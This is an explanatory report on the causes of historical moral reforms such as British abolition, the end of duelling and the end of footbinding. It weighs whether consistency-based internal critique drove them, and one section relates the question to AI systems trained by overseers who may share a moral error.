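# How past moral reforms were achieved and whether internal critique drove them

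## The question and the possible causes of moral reform

In a moral reform, a society gives up a practice that most of its members once thought acceptable and comes to see it as wrong. The usual examples are the abolition of slavery, the end of duelling in Europe and of footbinding in China, and the extension of the vote to women. Historians, philosophers, economists and psychologists have tried to explain how such changes happen. Many philosophers give much of the credit to argument, especially argument that starts from values people already hold. Other writers point to new facts, money and power, sympathy, honour, or resistance by the people the practice harmed.

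The history of duelling is hard to reconcile with the view that arguments bring about moral reform. The Council of Trent, the assembly of Catholic bishops that answered the Reformation, condemned duelling in 1563, and Francis Bacon, then England's Attorney General, published a case against it in 1614. When Voltaire remarked that reason, religion and law all forbade the duel, this was already a truism. Yet English gentlemen were still fighting duels in 1852. In *The Life of Honor*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah (2012) concludes that the discovery of arguments against duelling cannot have ended it, because the arguments were there from the start.

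Slavery has a similar chronology. Four Dutch and German Quakers in Pennsylvania (Gerret Hendricks, Francis Daniel Pastorius, and Derick and Abraham op de Graeff) signed the handwritten *Germantown Protest* (1688) and sent it up through the Quaker hierarchy, where the Yearly Meeting declined to comment. George Keith's *An Exhortation & Caution to Friends Concerning Buying or Keeping of Negroes* (1693) was, according to the bibliographer Charles Evans, the first protest against slavery printed in America. In 1700 the Boston judge Samuel Sewall published an antislavery tract that the Massachusetts Historical Society, in *The Selling of Joseph*, identifies as the first in New England. Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807 and colonial slavery in 1833. The United States abolished slavery in 1865.

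However, antislavery arguments may have been in print long before many people read them. A historian of slavery who reviewed Appiah's book on honour for The New York Review of Books objected that large numbers of Britons, French and Americans encountered these arguments only in the late eighteenth century, and that the first antislavery societies date from 1775 onwards. Counted from then, the delay in Britain shrinks from more than a century to a few decades. The long gap is therefore good evidence that a sound argument in print does not end a practice by itself, but much weaker evidence that the argument had no effect once people had heard it.

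A recognised moral error is a moral judgment that most people once held and most now reject, such as the acceptance of slavery. This report assumes, without trying to prove it, that slavery, duelling, footbinding and the exclusion of women from the vote were wrong. *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, a post on the Blog of the APA, notes that many philosophers treat abolition as so plainly an improvement that it needs no further defence, and adds that wide agreement is good but defeasible evidence. The post also cites a 2020 survey in which 94% of Swedes and 7% of Nigerians said society should accept homosexuality, so a judgment may be a recognised error in one country but not in another.

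### Internal critique

Internal critique is criticism of a practice that appeals only to values or texts its defenders already accept. Suppose a village library has a rule that any resident may borrow books, but the librarian turns away tenants. A tenant who objects by citing the rule is making an internal critique, because she asks the librarian to follow it without appealing to any new value.

The main form of internal critique is the consistency argument, in which a critic shows that two cases are alike in every respect you count as relevant, so you must judge them alike. Suppose a father scolds his daughter for reading at dinner but lets his son do it. When pressed, he agrees that only rudeness matters and that the son's book is as rude as hers. He can now scold both children, scold neither, or find a difference he had overlooked, and the argument does not determine which. This is a real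 limit, because a slaveholder who saw the inconsistency could keep his slaves and change the principle, as some Southern politicians did when they denied that all men are created equal.

External criticism appeals to a value the defenders do not hold. A neighbour who tells the father that parents should never scold children may be right, but the father has no reason of his own to listen. Fraser (2023), in *The Limits of Immanent Critique*, says such criticism lacks practical authority, meaning that the people addressed do not treat its principle as a reason to act. Fraser contrasts two eighteenth-century feminists. Mary Wollstonecraft appealed to standards her readers accepted by arguing that educated women make better wives and more sensible mothers. Olympe de Gouges argued that women should have education because they are men's equals, which Fraser interprets as demanding a new standard.

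The two can be hard to tell apart, because whether a critique is internal depends on which values one thinks the audience had already accepted, and people often disagree about that. De Gouges, for example, wrote in 1791, two years after the French revolutionaries had declared that men are born equal in rights, and one can read her as holding them to their word. Fraser also separates internal critique from "immanent" critique, a tradition descending from Hegel and Marx. The internal critic of a meritocracy complains that birth still counts for more than talent. The immanent critic says that a meritocracy must fail by its own standard, since the successful will always pass their advantages to their children, and that the ideal itself therefore has to change.

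The Germantown Quakers argued from consistency. Their readers feared capture at sea by Turkish slavers and thought such slavery terrible. These readers also accepted the golden rule, which the four Quakers took to apply "making no difference of what generation, descent, or color they are." The Quakers concluded that buying Africans was no better than what the Turks did, and was worse when done by people who called themselves Christians. They argued in the same way that anyone who thinks stealing unlawful must also refuse to buy stolen goods, and that many of these Africans had been stolen.

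### What each cause would leave behind

The same short protest also warned that slavery was giving Pennsylvania a bad name in Europe, that it discouraged settlers from coming, and that the enslaved might one day fight for their freedom. If the Yearly Meeting had agreed to the protest, the text alone would not show which of its arguments had succeeded. The wording of an appeal is evidence of what its writers hoped would persuade people. Learning what did persuade them requires looking at when people changed, who changed first and who bore the losses.

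If internal critique drove reform, change should come fairly soon after many people meet the argument. It should start among those who take the premise most seriously, such as devout readers of the Bible, and they should change even when it is against their own interests. Defenders should also feel a need to answer, as John Saffin, a Boston merchant and slaveholder, did in 1701 with a printed reply to Sewall. But the golden rule is very old. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that if abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several independent abolitionist movements across history, but only one lasted and succeeded. This is evidence against explaining abolition solely by a value that many societies had held for centuries. Even if the value was necessary, something else must explain the timing.

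Argument can also change moral views indirectly. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, call moral reasoning a direct cause of progress if many people reason their way to the new view. It is an indirect cause if only a few do and the view then spreads by other means, such as the prestige of its holders, legal pressure or conformity. If reasoning was a direct cause, ordinary people should give reasons in their letters and diaries for having changed their minds. If it was an indirect cause, we would expect a small network of early converts and then a rapid spread among people who offer few reasons or none.

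New facts may concern what a group of people is like (that women can do a job men said they couldn't) or how others treat them (what happens on a slave ship). If new facts caused a reform, a discovery or disclosure should come shortly before it, and well-informed people should change first, whether or not they profit from the practice. Footbinding doesn't fit this pattern well, at least for facts about suffering. Many centuries before the practice ended, a Song dynasty writer quoted by Appiah described the limitless pain it caused small children.

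A change in interests is a shift in who gains or loses from a practice, or in how much power those people have. If such changes cause reform, it should come when the practice stops being profitable, or soon after its opponents gain votes or seats. The people who still profit should resist longest, and the reformers should give up little themselves. This can happen without anyone intending reform. *Moral Teleology* (Sauer 2023) cites economists who called washing machines and other large household appliances "engines of liberation" because they freed women's time for paid work. But American women won the vote nationwide in 1920, before most homes had a washing machine, so the appliances seem to explain women's employment better than their suffrage.

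Expanded sympathy means coming to feel concern for people or animals whose suffering previously moved one little. It would be expected to follow vivid testimony or personal contact and to extend to other groups, so that people who begin to pity slaves also begin to pity prisoners and child labourers. The British evidence is mixed. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books notes that charitable campaigns for prisoners, the insane and abandoned infants came just before the campaign against the slave trade, but also that the politicians who ended British slavery seemed unmoved by the starving Irish and by children working in the mills. In the case of John Newton, a slave-ship captain who became a clergyman, the abolitionist movement seems to have produced the sympathy. Newton had no scruples about the trade while he worked in it. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the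 bottom up* recounts that he came to look back on it with horror only when abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

Honour is entitlement to respect under a code that a group shares, and the code may conflict with what its members think morally right. An honour explanation suits cases where the arguments against a practice are old but the change is fast. If honour drove the change, reformers should talk about shame and ridicule. The people with the most status to lose should change first and others should copy them, while those who refuse should face contempt more than financial loss. Appiah favours this explanation for the end of both duelling and footbinding.

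Contention is active resistance to a practice, such as revolt, flight, strike, boycott or protest, which makes a claim others cannot ignore. If contention caused reform, the people wronged by the practice should act first. Concessions should follow outbreaks of resistance, and should come soonest where resistance is hardest to suppress. Their opponents might change their beliefs only afterwards. Contention can also prompt what looks like pure argument. According to the Massachusetts Historical Society, Sewall seems to have written partly in response to a petition for the freedom of Adam, whom Saffin had promised to release and then kept. Adam won his freedom in 1703 after years in the courts. Contention also continues after the law changes. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, argues that after abolition in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, the freed people's disputes over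 their terms of work were critical in shaping what others understood freedom to mean.

### Beliefs, laws and behaviour

"Reform" can mean that people think differently, that the law changes, or that people stop the practice. One of these often happens without the others. Patrick Henry (1773), in *Patrick Henry to Robert Pleasants*, thanked a Quaker correspondent for an antislavery book and called slavery an abominable practice. He then admitted that he owned slaves he had bought himself, because of "ye. general inconvenience of living without them", and wrote of this, "I will not, I cannot justify it." Henry was already convinced that slavery was wrong, but this did not lead him to free the people he held.

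Alexander Hamilton is an even harder case, because the law and his own beliefs were both against duelling. Before he met Aaron Burr in 1804, he wrote down his moral and religious objections to the practice, and both New York and New Jersey had outlawed it. He fought anyway and died. The National Park Service's *Hamilton-Burr Duel* quotes his reason, which was that his ability to be useful in future public crises would probably depend on "conformity with public prejudice in this particular." Laws also failed against footbinding. China's Manchu rulers opposed it and tried from time to time to stamp it out, with little success, long before it disappeared.

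Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs normally change before institutions do. Michele Moody-Adams thinks that, in the standard case, people gain a moral insight and then build it into their institutions. In *Moral progress in beliefs and practices*, written for Justice Everywhere, Julia Hermann replies that people partly discover what justice requires by drafting laws and trying out policies, so beliefs and practices alter each other. The disagreement affects how to read the evidence. A vote in Parliament is direct evidence about law but only indirect evidence about belief, and the reverse is true of an opinion survey.

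### Terms from the research

Suppose English towns where an antislavery lecturer spoke sent more signatures to Parliament than towns without a lecture. The lecture may have persuaded people, or towns with a large Methodist chapel may have been more likely both to invite lecturers and to sign petitions. In the second case, the chapel would be a confounder, a third factor that produces both the supposed cause and the effect, so that they occur together without one causing the other. Rehren and Blunden give the example of a finding that people who keep a phone in their breast pocket get more lung cancer. Many of them keep it there because they carry cigarettes in their other pockets.

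The lecturer may also have chosen towns where opinion had already turned. That would be reverse causation, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. Rehren and Blunden raise this worry about moral speeches in general, since many speakers may be joining a shift in opinion that has already begun.

A randomised trial deals with both problems. Researchers draw lots to decide which towns hear the lecture, so any other differences between the two groups are due to chance. Nobody can run such a trial on eighteenth-century events, which is one reason the standard of proof for historical causes is hard to meet. The nearest substitute is a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that divides people into groups for reasons unrelated to the outcome. If the lecturer's coach broke down halfway through the tour, researchers could fairly compare the towns he reached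 with those he didn't, provided he had not planned to visit the friendliest towns first.

An instrumental variable is a factor that changes the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Rain on the evening of the lecture could be one. Suppose rainy towns had, on average, 100 fewer listeners than dry towns of similar size and later sent 20 fewer signatures. Dividing 20 by 100 gives an estimate of one extra signature for every five extra listeners. If the rain also kept people away from the table where they would have signed, the estimate is invalid, because lower attendance at the lecture caused only part of the shortfall.

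### Overseers who share an error

The causes of past moral reforms bear on a current problem with AI systems. Developers shape how these systems behave partly by training them on human judgments. In one common method, people mark the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the system towards answers that the second model would score highly. Some developers also use written principles, but people choose those too. An overseer is the person or group whose judgments train, assess or correct an AI system. When overseers misjudge a piece of mathematics, a proof checker can expose the mistake because it supplies a ground truth, meaning an answer that can be known independently of the judgment being tested and used to check it. Moral questions have no such checker. If Saffin and his fellow slaveholders had been the overseers of an AI system in 1701,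 it would probably have learned to defend slavery. Adding overseers from the same circle would not have helped, because they would have shared the error and so there would have been no disagreement to reveal it.

The system also could not simply have announced that slavery was wrong, because its overseers could not have told a moral insight from a fault in training. It would have had to start from values they already held and show them that two of their own judgments conflicted. This is internal critique with a machine as the critic, and how much to expect from it depends in part on how often internal critique has changed people's minds or conduct in the past. The overseers would also need some way to tell whether a change of mind was an improvement. *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson, 2023) addresses this problem for whole societies and proposes judging the process of change, which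 avoids assuming the answer in advance. On this view, a new norm has a better claim to be progress if people reached it by reducing their biases or by trying out a different way of living.

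## Theories that credit moral reasoning, and the proof they need

Most philosophers who credit reasoning with moral reform think it works by exposing inconsistency. The best-known version is in Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981). Singer imagines people who have to defend their conduct to the rest of their group. "It benefits me" won't satisfy the others, so each member has to offer reasons that any other could accept, which means treating one's own interests as no more important than a neighbour's. Someone who accepts this will struggle to explain why outsiders' interests should count for less. Singer thinks the same reasoning eventually extends to all human beings and to animals. The philosopher Joshua May, in *Moral Progress for Better Apes*, complains that the exact mechanism is opaque. It is much less clear what makes an ordinary person follow this reasoning than where Singer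 thinks it leads.

Michael Walzer gives philosophers less credit. He attributes moral progress mostly to "(workmanlike) social criticism and political struggle", in a passage that Moody-Adams quotes with approval in *Making Space for Justice*. Walzer's critic usually practises internal critique, speaking from within a tradition and holding its members to what they already profess. Moody-Adams extends the idea to social movements, which she regards as a form of moral inquiry. In her account, a movement has to persuade people that something is an injustice, that a reasonable remedy exists, and that the remedy is achievable. A person can accept that slavery is unjust and still believe that nobody could run a sugar colony without it. She also describes a division of labour in which some people march, strike or boycott while writers and preachers supply the criticism. If she is right, argument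 and protest usually occur together, so it is hard to say how much either would have done alone.

### Consistency reasoning

The philosophers Kumar and Campbell (2023) summarise the most detailed theory of this kind in *Precis of A Better Ape*. Its central idea is consistency reasoning, the thinking people do when they take a consistency argument seriously or notice the inconsistency themselves.

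Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, retells their main illustration, which comes from occupied Norway. Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapsed snow-blind and near death at a family's door. The mother admired him but knew the Nazis would murder her family if they found him there, so she said with great reluctance that the family had to give him up. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in Jan's position. The family found the thought of surrendering Marius repulsive. They could see no morally relevant difference between the two young men and came to feel bound to rescue Jan despite the risk.

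Paulo, following Campbell, calls the conflict in this story a practical inconsistency, meaning that if the two cases were a single case, the two responses would lead to incompatible actions, here hiding a man and handing him over. The mother's first two judgments did not contradict each other, since they were about different people, and nobody in the story states a general principle.

Paulo divides the process into five steps and illustrates them with another of Singer's examples. Most people think they must save a child drowning in a nearby pond, even if it ruins a new suit. Many also think they may spend spare money on luxuries when it could feed a starving child abroad. These are quick, intuitive responses (step 1). On slower reflection, the person notices that the cases look alike although the responses differ, and considers a possible explanation, such as distance (step 2). If distance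 doesn't seem to matter morally, the person finds the inconsistency unpleasant and wants to resolve it (step 3). They can revise whichever judgment is less tenable or propose a new difference, for instance that many other people could help the starving child (step 4). A new case can test that proposal (step 5). Singer puts idle bystanders around the pond and asks whether their presence cancels the duty to save the child. If it doesn't, the proposed difference fails and the person returns to the first step.

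A person can respond to any consistency argument by revising either judgment. The mother could have concluded that a family in Oslo should surrender Marius too. May says the model isn't inherently progressive, since people who condemned homosexuality and then learned that someone they loved was gay could have rejected that person as well.

Kumar and Campbell argue that accurate factual beliefs make moral reasoning more likely to improve people's moral views. In their account of British abolition, white Britons at first thought Africans less intelligent than themselves and lacking in moral character. Over about fifty years of debate in churches, pubs, newspapers and Parliament, eyewitness reports and the testimony of former slaves convinced most of them otherwise. They already believed that nobody may own a white person. Once they stopped believing that Africans differed in these ways, Kumar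 and Campbell say, many realised that nobody may own an African either. The theory also holds that false beliefs, segregation and autocratic government make inconsistencies harder to see, and that moral views then get worse.

On one account, the growing acceptance of gay people was a feedback loop. Because sexual orientation is often invisible and spread more or less at random across families, many people discovered that a friend, teacher or relative they already admired was gay. Their low opinion of gay people in general now conflicted with their high opinion of that person, formed over years. As attitudes softened, more gay people came out, and more of their friends and relatives faced the same conflict.

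Contact alone can't be enough to improve attitudes. In her review of Kumar and Campbell's *A Better Ape* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Louise Antony points out that slaveholding families had close and often intimate contact with the people they enslaved, yet slavery in the American South thrived for generations. Kumar and Campbell's answer in the book is that the two groups lived side by side but in segregated roles. This deals with the counterexample, but if only the right kind of contact counts, and one can recognise it only by checking whether attitudes improved, the theory predicts very little. In *Response to Louise Antony*, Kumar and Campbell (2023) also say that they are describing one mechanism among many and don't claim it is more powerful than the others. That claim is much easier to defend, but it leaves open how much of any actual reform the mechanism explains.

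### Rehren and Blunden's objection

Rehren and Blunden argue that the evidence for theories that credit moral reasoning is so weak that it should not change anyone's confidence in them at all, though they do not argue that the theories are false. They focus on reasoning as a direct cause and ask how large a share of a reform it would have to explain, a figure the theorists do not give. If reasoning was the main cause of 10% of the changes of mind about homosexuality, it might count as an important cause, but at half a percent it probably would not.

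Rehren and Blunden distinguish two lines of argument. In the general line, a theorist shows that reasoning is good at changing moral beliefs and infers that it probably changed them in the past. Kumar and Campbell rely here on experiments in which the order of two trolley dilemmas slightly shifts people's answers. In the reforms in question, people went from thinking slavery just to thinking it unjust, which is a far bigger change. Small shifts could add up if a slaveholder lost a little confidence each time he thought the matter through, but he would have to do so fairly often, and each loss would have to last until the next time. Rehren and Blunden know of no research that has followed the same people over time to find out whether either happens.

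The specific argument concerns particular reforms. Kumar and Campbell try to show that better factual beliefs led to better moral beliefs in cases such as Britain before abolition, and then that consistency reasoning explains the connection. Other writers make the same argument about public speeches instead of factual beliefs. Nobody has the evidence needed for either step.

The historical case studies mostly show that accurate information became available, but people may ignore it. Over three decades, the internet has made scientific information much easier to find, yet average scientific knowledge has barely changed.

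Even if people did learn the facts, totals for a whole population can't show whether the people who learned them were the ones who changed their moral views. In a town of 100 people, for example, 30 might learn how captives are treated on slave ships and 30 might come to think slavery wrong. The theory requires the same people to have done both, because reasoning happens within individuals, but the overlap could be anything from 0 to 30.

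| People who learned the facts and changed their view | Share of the 30 informed people who changed | Share of the other 70 who changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 43% |
| 9 | 30% | 30% |
| 14 | 47% | 23% |
| 30 | 100% | 0% |

If 9 of the informed people changed their minds, they were no more likely to do so than anyone else. If none of them did, everyone who changed did so without the facts. A historian who knows only that 30 people were informed and 30 changed their minds can't tell these towns apart from the one where every informed person changed and nobody else did.

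Even a complete overlap would not rule out reverse causation, since people who have turned against slavery may seek out reports about slave ships. Rehren and Blunden mention a similar doubt about contact between groups, which is correlated with less prejudice. Contact may reduce prejudice, or people who have become less prejudiced may stop avoiding the other group. Rehren and Blunden found no attempt by Kumar and Campbell, or by the others who argue this way, to establish which change came first.

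A confounder could also explain the correlation. In the town with an overlap of 14, informed people were twice as likely to change their view. Suppose that 25 of the townspeople belong to a chapel whose minister hands out pamphlets about the slave trade and also preaches that slavery is a sin. Of the 15 members who read the pamphlet, 12 turn against slavery, as do 8 of the 10 who don't read it, so the rate is 80% either way. Among the 75 people outside the chapel, 15 learn the facts from a newspaper and 2 of them change their view, as do 8 of the 60 who learn nothing, so the rate is about 13% either way. Learning the facts made no difference in either group, and the chapel produced the entire apparent effect. The possible confounders that Rehren and Blunden list include personality, education, rising prosperity and pressure to conform. They claim only that nobody has ruled these out, not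 that any of them was at work.

Finally, even if the facts did change people's minds, they might have done so through pity, guilt or outrage, without anyone comparing two cases. Researchers normally settle such questions by measuring the proposed link, in this case moral reasoning, but nobody measured how much of it went on in eighteenth-century Britain. Psychologists studying contact between groups today have found that it seems to reduce prejudice mainly by easing anxiety and increasing empathy, and less by providing new knowledge. This counts somewhat against Kumar and Campbell, who treat contact as a major source of the facts that people reason from. It also affects their account of gay rights, since love for a gay relative could change people's minds whether or not they noticed an inconsistency in their views.

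Rehren and Blunden conclude that the specific line is, "at least for the moment, dead", though they think better studies could repair the general line. One might object that by this standard we would know the cause of almost nothing in history. They reply that these theorists need strong evidence because they make far-reaching causal claims and then advise activists. That seems fair, but historians do have some individual-level evidence. Letters, diaries and memoirs can establish who read what and when they changed. Such records come mostly from people who could write and wanted to explain themselves, so they can support claims about a few reformers much better than claims about a nation.

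### A reply, and the indirect route

Victor Kumar and Joshua May defend reasoning in a chapter that cites Rehren and Blunden's paper. They think pessimists rely on caricatures of reasoning, weak science, and misreadings of good science. They describe three forms of reasoning that can improve moral attitudes and behaviour on matters such as charitable giving, gay rights and meat-eating. People can apply a general rule to a case (principle reasoning), compare cases with each other (consistency reasoning), or treat what others think or do as evidence of what is right (social proof). Kumar and May hold that reasoning is integral to moral progress, particularly within social networks whose members trust and respect one another.

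May had already given an example of how such trust can change minds. Megan Phelps-Roper belonged to the Westboro Baptist Church in Kansas, which is infamous for condemning homosexuality and protesting at soldiers' funerals. She credits her change of mind to people on Twitter who argued with her kindly and respectfully, some of whom became her friends. May contrasts this with mere proximity, saying that Black and white people mix more in Alabama than in California but that racism is no rarer in Alabama.

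The reply is strongest against the view that argument never moves anyone, which Rehren and Blunden don't hold. They say that we don't know how much reasoning contributed to past reforms, and evidence about meat-eating today can't supply the missing records about slavery. The emphasis on trust also makes it harder to isolate the effect of argument. Phelps-Roper's friends gave her both arguments and friendship, and the friendship alone might have been enough. To separate the two, a researcher would have to compare people who hear an argument from someone they trust with people who only learn that the trusted person holds the view.

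Social proof is an odd thing to count as reasoning in this dispute. If a townsman turns against slavery because neighbours he respects have done so, he is using social proof on Kumar and May's account, but he may only be conforming on Rehren and Blunden's, which would place him on the indirect route. Counting him as a reasoner makes reasoning a direct cause of far more moral change, but mostly by broadening the definition of reasoning.

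It may be better to defend reasoning as an indirect cause, a possibility that Rehren and Blunden's paper leaves aside. Suppose that 3 of the 100 townspeople reason their way to the new view and 27 follow them out of respect, habit or fear of disapproval. Few of the 30 converts would need to know anything about slave ships, so a small overlap between the informed and the converted wouldn't count against this account. The 3 reasoners may also have left tracts and letters, as the Germantown Quakers did. Law can spread a conclusion further still. Antony mentions Elizabeth Freeman, an enslaved woman who sued for her freedom in Massachusetts in 1781 on the ground that slavery was inconsistent with the state's new constitution, and won. Her consistency argument had to persuade a court, but not the man who held her.

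This version does not require individual-level data about whole populations, but a historian still has to show that reasons moved the few converts and that the view would not have spread, or not so soon, without them. If rising prosperity made the 3 willing to think and the 27 willing to follow, prosperity is a confounder again. The Germantown protest shows that good reasoning can fail to bring about reform, since it was well argued and the Yearly Meeting did nothing.

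Kumar and Campbell can't easily fall back on the indirect version either. According to Rehren and Blunden, Kumar and Campbell's model excludes the influence of prestigious people, and they expect reasoned progress to last longer because people appreciate the reasons for it. The 27 followers don't appreciate the reasons, and would presumably have followed respected neighbours in the opposite direction too.

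### Social and economic conditions

Some philosophers think these theories rest on a mistaken assumption. Nigel Pleasants notes that for thousands of years people generally accepted slavery as natural, necessary and inevitable. Serious challenges began only towards the end of the eighteenth century, and within a hundred years the slave systems were gone. Pleasants thinks the facts fit badly with the common-sense explanation that people acted against slavery because they came to see it as evil. In his view, people had gone along with slavery because practical barriers kept them from conceiving that their society could do without it, not because they were ignorant of its moral status.

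Patrick Henry fits Pleasants's explanation well. He called slavery abominable but kept his slaves because living without them would be inconvenient, so he had nothing left to learn from internal critique. The explanation also makes sense of Moody-Adams's observation that movements have to show both that a wrong exists and that a remedy is possible. It is less obviously right about people in Britain who owned no slaves and had much less to give up. Moral criticism could also help remove the practical barriers, because someone convinced that a practice is wrong has a motive to look for alternatives.

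Julia Hermann argued against Moody-Adams that beliefs and practices alter each other. She thinks moral progress comes mainly from changes in the social and economic conditions in which people judge and act, and in what they are able to know. Kumar and Campbell also include knowledge and social structure in their feedback loop, so they differ from Hermann largely in emphasis. They concentrate on what people do with new knowledge, while she concentrates on the conditions that make it available and let people act on it.

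Rehren and Blunden say that whether these accounts succeed is also an empirical question, and that history, political science and economics will matter more than psychology in answering it. Economic conditions leave evidence in prices, wages and trade figures, while most moral reasoning leaves none. Historians may therefore find it easier to detect changed interests than moral reasoning, even in a reform where both mattered equally.

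### Judging a change by the process behind it

A theory of what causes moral *progress* also needs a way to tell whether a change was progress. To avoid assuming the answer, the philosopher Philip Kitcher, like Elizabeth Anderson, looks at the process that produced the change.

*Vindicating universalism* (Blunden and Lane, 2024) explains the idea with an analogy from medicine. Someone who points to healthier patients as proof that a drug works is assuming that the patients are typical, that the drug caused the recovery and that there are no hidden side effects. Double-blind trials and long follow-up provide a much more secure basis for confidence because they guard against known sources of error. Anderson and Kitcher look for similar safeguards in moral inquiry. Before abolition, powerful people dominated the discussion of slavery and could exclude enslaved people's perspectives or make them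 sound unreasonable. Anderson and Kitcher would give equal weight to everyone a practice affects. They would also use experiments in living, in which people try a different arrangement and find out what its drawbacks are and whom it benefits.

Blunden and Lane are sympathetic, but they think the method contains a moral premise that it was supposed to do without. They call this premise moral universalism, the view that all human beings have equal moral standing simply because they are human. Universalism became widely accepted only recently, and support for it still varies a good deal around the world. A slaveholder who rejects universalism can reject the method too.

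Ignoring the enslaved was arguably bad method whatever one's values, because they knew more about slavery than anyone else. A planter who sincerely wants to know whether his slaves are content has a reason to ask them. But he has no reason to give their welfare the same weight as his own unless he already accepts the premise in dispute. Blunden and Lane support universalism in a different way, arguing that universalist norms help large groups of strangers cooperate, and do so best when people value the norms for their own sake. They present this as grounds for confidence in universalism and don't claim that it proves universalism true.

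Hanno Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, attacks a related theory by the critical theorist Rahel Jaeggi. She defines progress as a self-enriching learning process through which societies solve problems, and regression as the condition that blocks such learning. Sauer answers that learning is neither sufficient nor necessary for progress. To show that it isn't sufficient, he cites the Wannsee Conference of 1942, where officials applied what they had learned from experience to the problem of how to murder millions of people. To show that it isn't necessary, he argues that legal recognition of gay marriage required no new capacity for solving problems, because it gave more people access to a solution that already existed. Sauer thinks we should say openly that some ways of living are better than others, and judge changes by their results.

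He still has to explain why present values deserve more trust than past ones. He proposes asking people who have tried both arrangements which they prefer, and he says he knows of no society that gave up slavery and later wanted it back. France is at least a partial counterexample, since it abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and Napoleon's government restored it in 1802. The test also depends on whom one asks. After emancipation in Jamaica, the freed people would surely have refused to return to slavery, while many planters would probably have welcomed it back. A majority preference settles the question only if each person's preference has equal weight, which is the universalist premise again.

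## Narrative history: why the British campaign against slavery began when it did

Antislavery tracts had been in print in English for about a century before anyone organised a national campaign in Britain. The campaign then took twenty years to end the British slave trade and another twenty-six to get a law passed against slavery in the colonies. Historians can date most of these steps closely, which provides a first test of any explanation. Whatever started the campaign must have been new, or newly important, in the 1780s.

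### From Quaker meetings to the act of 1833

For decades after the Germantown protest, Quakers argued about slavery mostly among themselves. Benjamin Lay, one of the fiercest critics, came to a meeting for worship dressed as a soldier and stabbed a hollowed-out Bible containing a bladder of red juice, which splattered the people nearby. The Quakers disowned him. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) recounts how they slowly turned against slavery. In 1758 they barred slaveholding members from positions of authority, and in 1774 English Quakers voted to expel slave traders. By 1776, Pennsylvania Quakers had to free their slaves or leave the Society of Friends.

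The courts took up the question in 1772. Charles Stewart had bought James Somerset in Boston, brought him to England and then tried to ship him to Jamaica. Granville Sharp, a government clerk who had taught himself the law to defend an earlier victim, helped Somerset bring a case. The judge, Lord Mansfield, freed Somerset and called slavery so "odious" that only positive law (law expressly laid down by a state) could support it. Much of the public concluded that slavery was illegal in England. Mansfield insisted he had ruled only that an owner could not force a slave out of the country, and in 1785 he ruled that black slaves in Britain had no right to wages.

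In May 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade in London. They campaigned against the trade rather than slavery itself, which many of them expected to decline once the trade ended. About a hundred petitions reached Parliament in 1788 and more than five hundred in 1792. The House of Commons voted that year to end the trade gradually, but the Lords postponed the matter, and war with revolutionary France soon made popular campaigning of any kind look dangerous. In 1806 Parliament banned British merchants from supplying slaves to foreign colonies, a ban that supporters could present as a war measure. The act of 1807 ended the rest of the trade.

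More than 700,000 people were still enslaved in the British West Indies when that act came into force. Taylor (2020), in *The West India Interest and the Parliamentary Defence of Slavery, 1823-33*, describes the movement as moribund for most of the next fifteen years. It revived in 1823, when the MP Thomas Fowell Buxton proposed gradual abolition. George Canning, the foreign secretary, persuaded the Commons to instead adopt two resolutions that promised progress without requiring any. The government imposed reforms on Trinidad in 1824, but the planters had drafted them. In 1831 younger abolitionists founded the Agency Committee to demand immediate emancipation, and at the 1832 election they got hundreds of candidates to pledge their support. Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833. It compensated the slaveholders, and most of the people it freed had to keep working for their former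 owners until 1838.

### Arguments that were already old

Most of the moral case against slavery made in 1787 had been made before. In 1749 the Baptist minister James Foster called slavery an outrageous violation of natural rights and asked how the English would like it if a stronger nation enslaved them. The Germantown Quakers had made almost the same argument about Turkish slavers in 1688. The philosopher Francis Hutcheson condemned slavery in a book published in the 1750s, after his death, and John Wesley, a founder of Methodism, did so in a pamphlet of 1774. Adam Smith added in 1776 that free labour would make the economy more prosperous.

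The men who could have changed the law had access to these arguments too. By 1768 printers in England had produced 1,500 copies of a tract by Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia Quaker, and every available member of Parliament had received one. Sharp's tract of 1769 got one review and no public reaction. Ten years later he recorded that most of the lords he spoke to in private abhorred the slave trade and wished to suppress it. The earlier objection that the arguments had not yet reached many people therefore applies much more to the general public than to Parliament.

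One real change came in the middle of the eighteenth century, when writers began to treat a long-standing argument for slavery as a convenient fiction. The argument was that captives in a just war owed their lives to their captors, so slavery was a merciful substitute for death. In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown gives such shifts more weight than he did in his book on the subject. He still thinks that people rarely act on a moral view just because they hold it. He says he eats a good deal of meat even though he regards the practice as indefensible, and he suspects that many eighteenth-century Britons thought about slavery in much the same way.

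### Brown's explanation

Brown begins with the Quakers of Pennsylvania, where slavery existed but was not essential. In the northern colonies enslaved people usually made up 5 or 10% of the population, and they did work that poor white people did too. A Quaker in Philadelphia could therefore condemn slavery without proposing to overturn society, whereas Quaker dissent on the subject never took hold in Barbados, whose economy depended on sugar. Quakers also had no fixed creed and no priesthood that could declare a critic's views illegitimate. In the mid-eighteenth century many of them feared that they were less devout than their grandparents, and refusing to own slaves became a way of showing what it meant to be a Quaker. At first they did not plan to convert anyone else to this view. When the Americans asked the Quakers of London to lobby Parliament, the Londoners, some of them rich and well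 connected, declined in order to avoid controversy.

The quarrel between Britain and its American colonies gave the question a much larger audience. Colonists who objected to new taxes could not easily claim British rights, because the British constitution made Parliament sovereign, so they turned to natural rights, which people have whatever Parliament decides. Benezet and other Quakers soon asked about the natural rights of slaves. British writers asked the same thing with more hostility, arguing that slave owners could not really believe in natural rights and simply didn't want to pay their taxes. The Americans replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Brown told 80,000 Hours that neither side was proposing to free anyone when it made these accusations.

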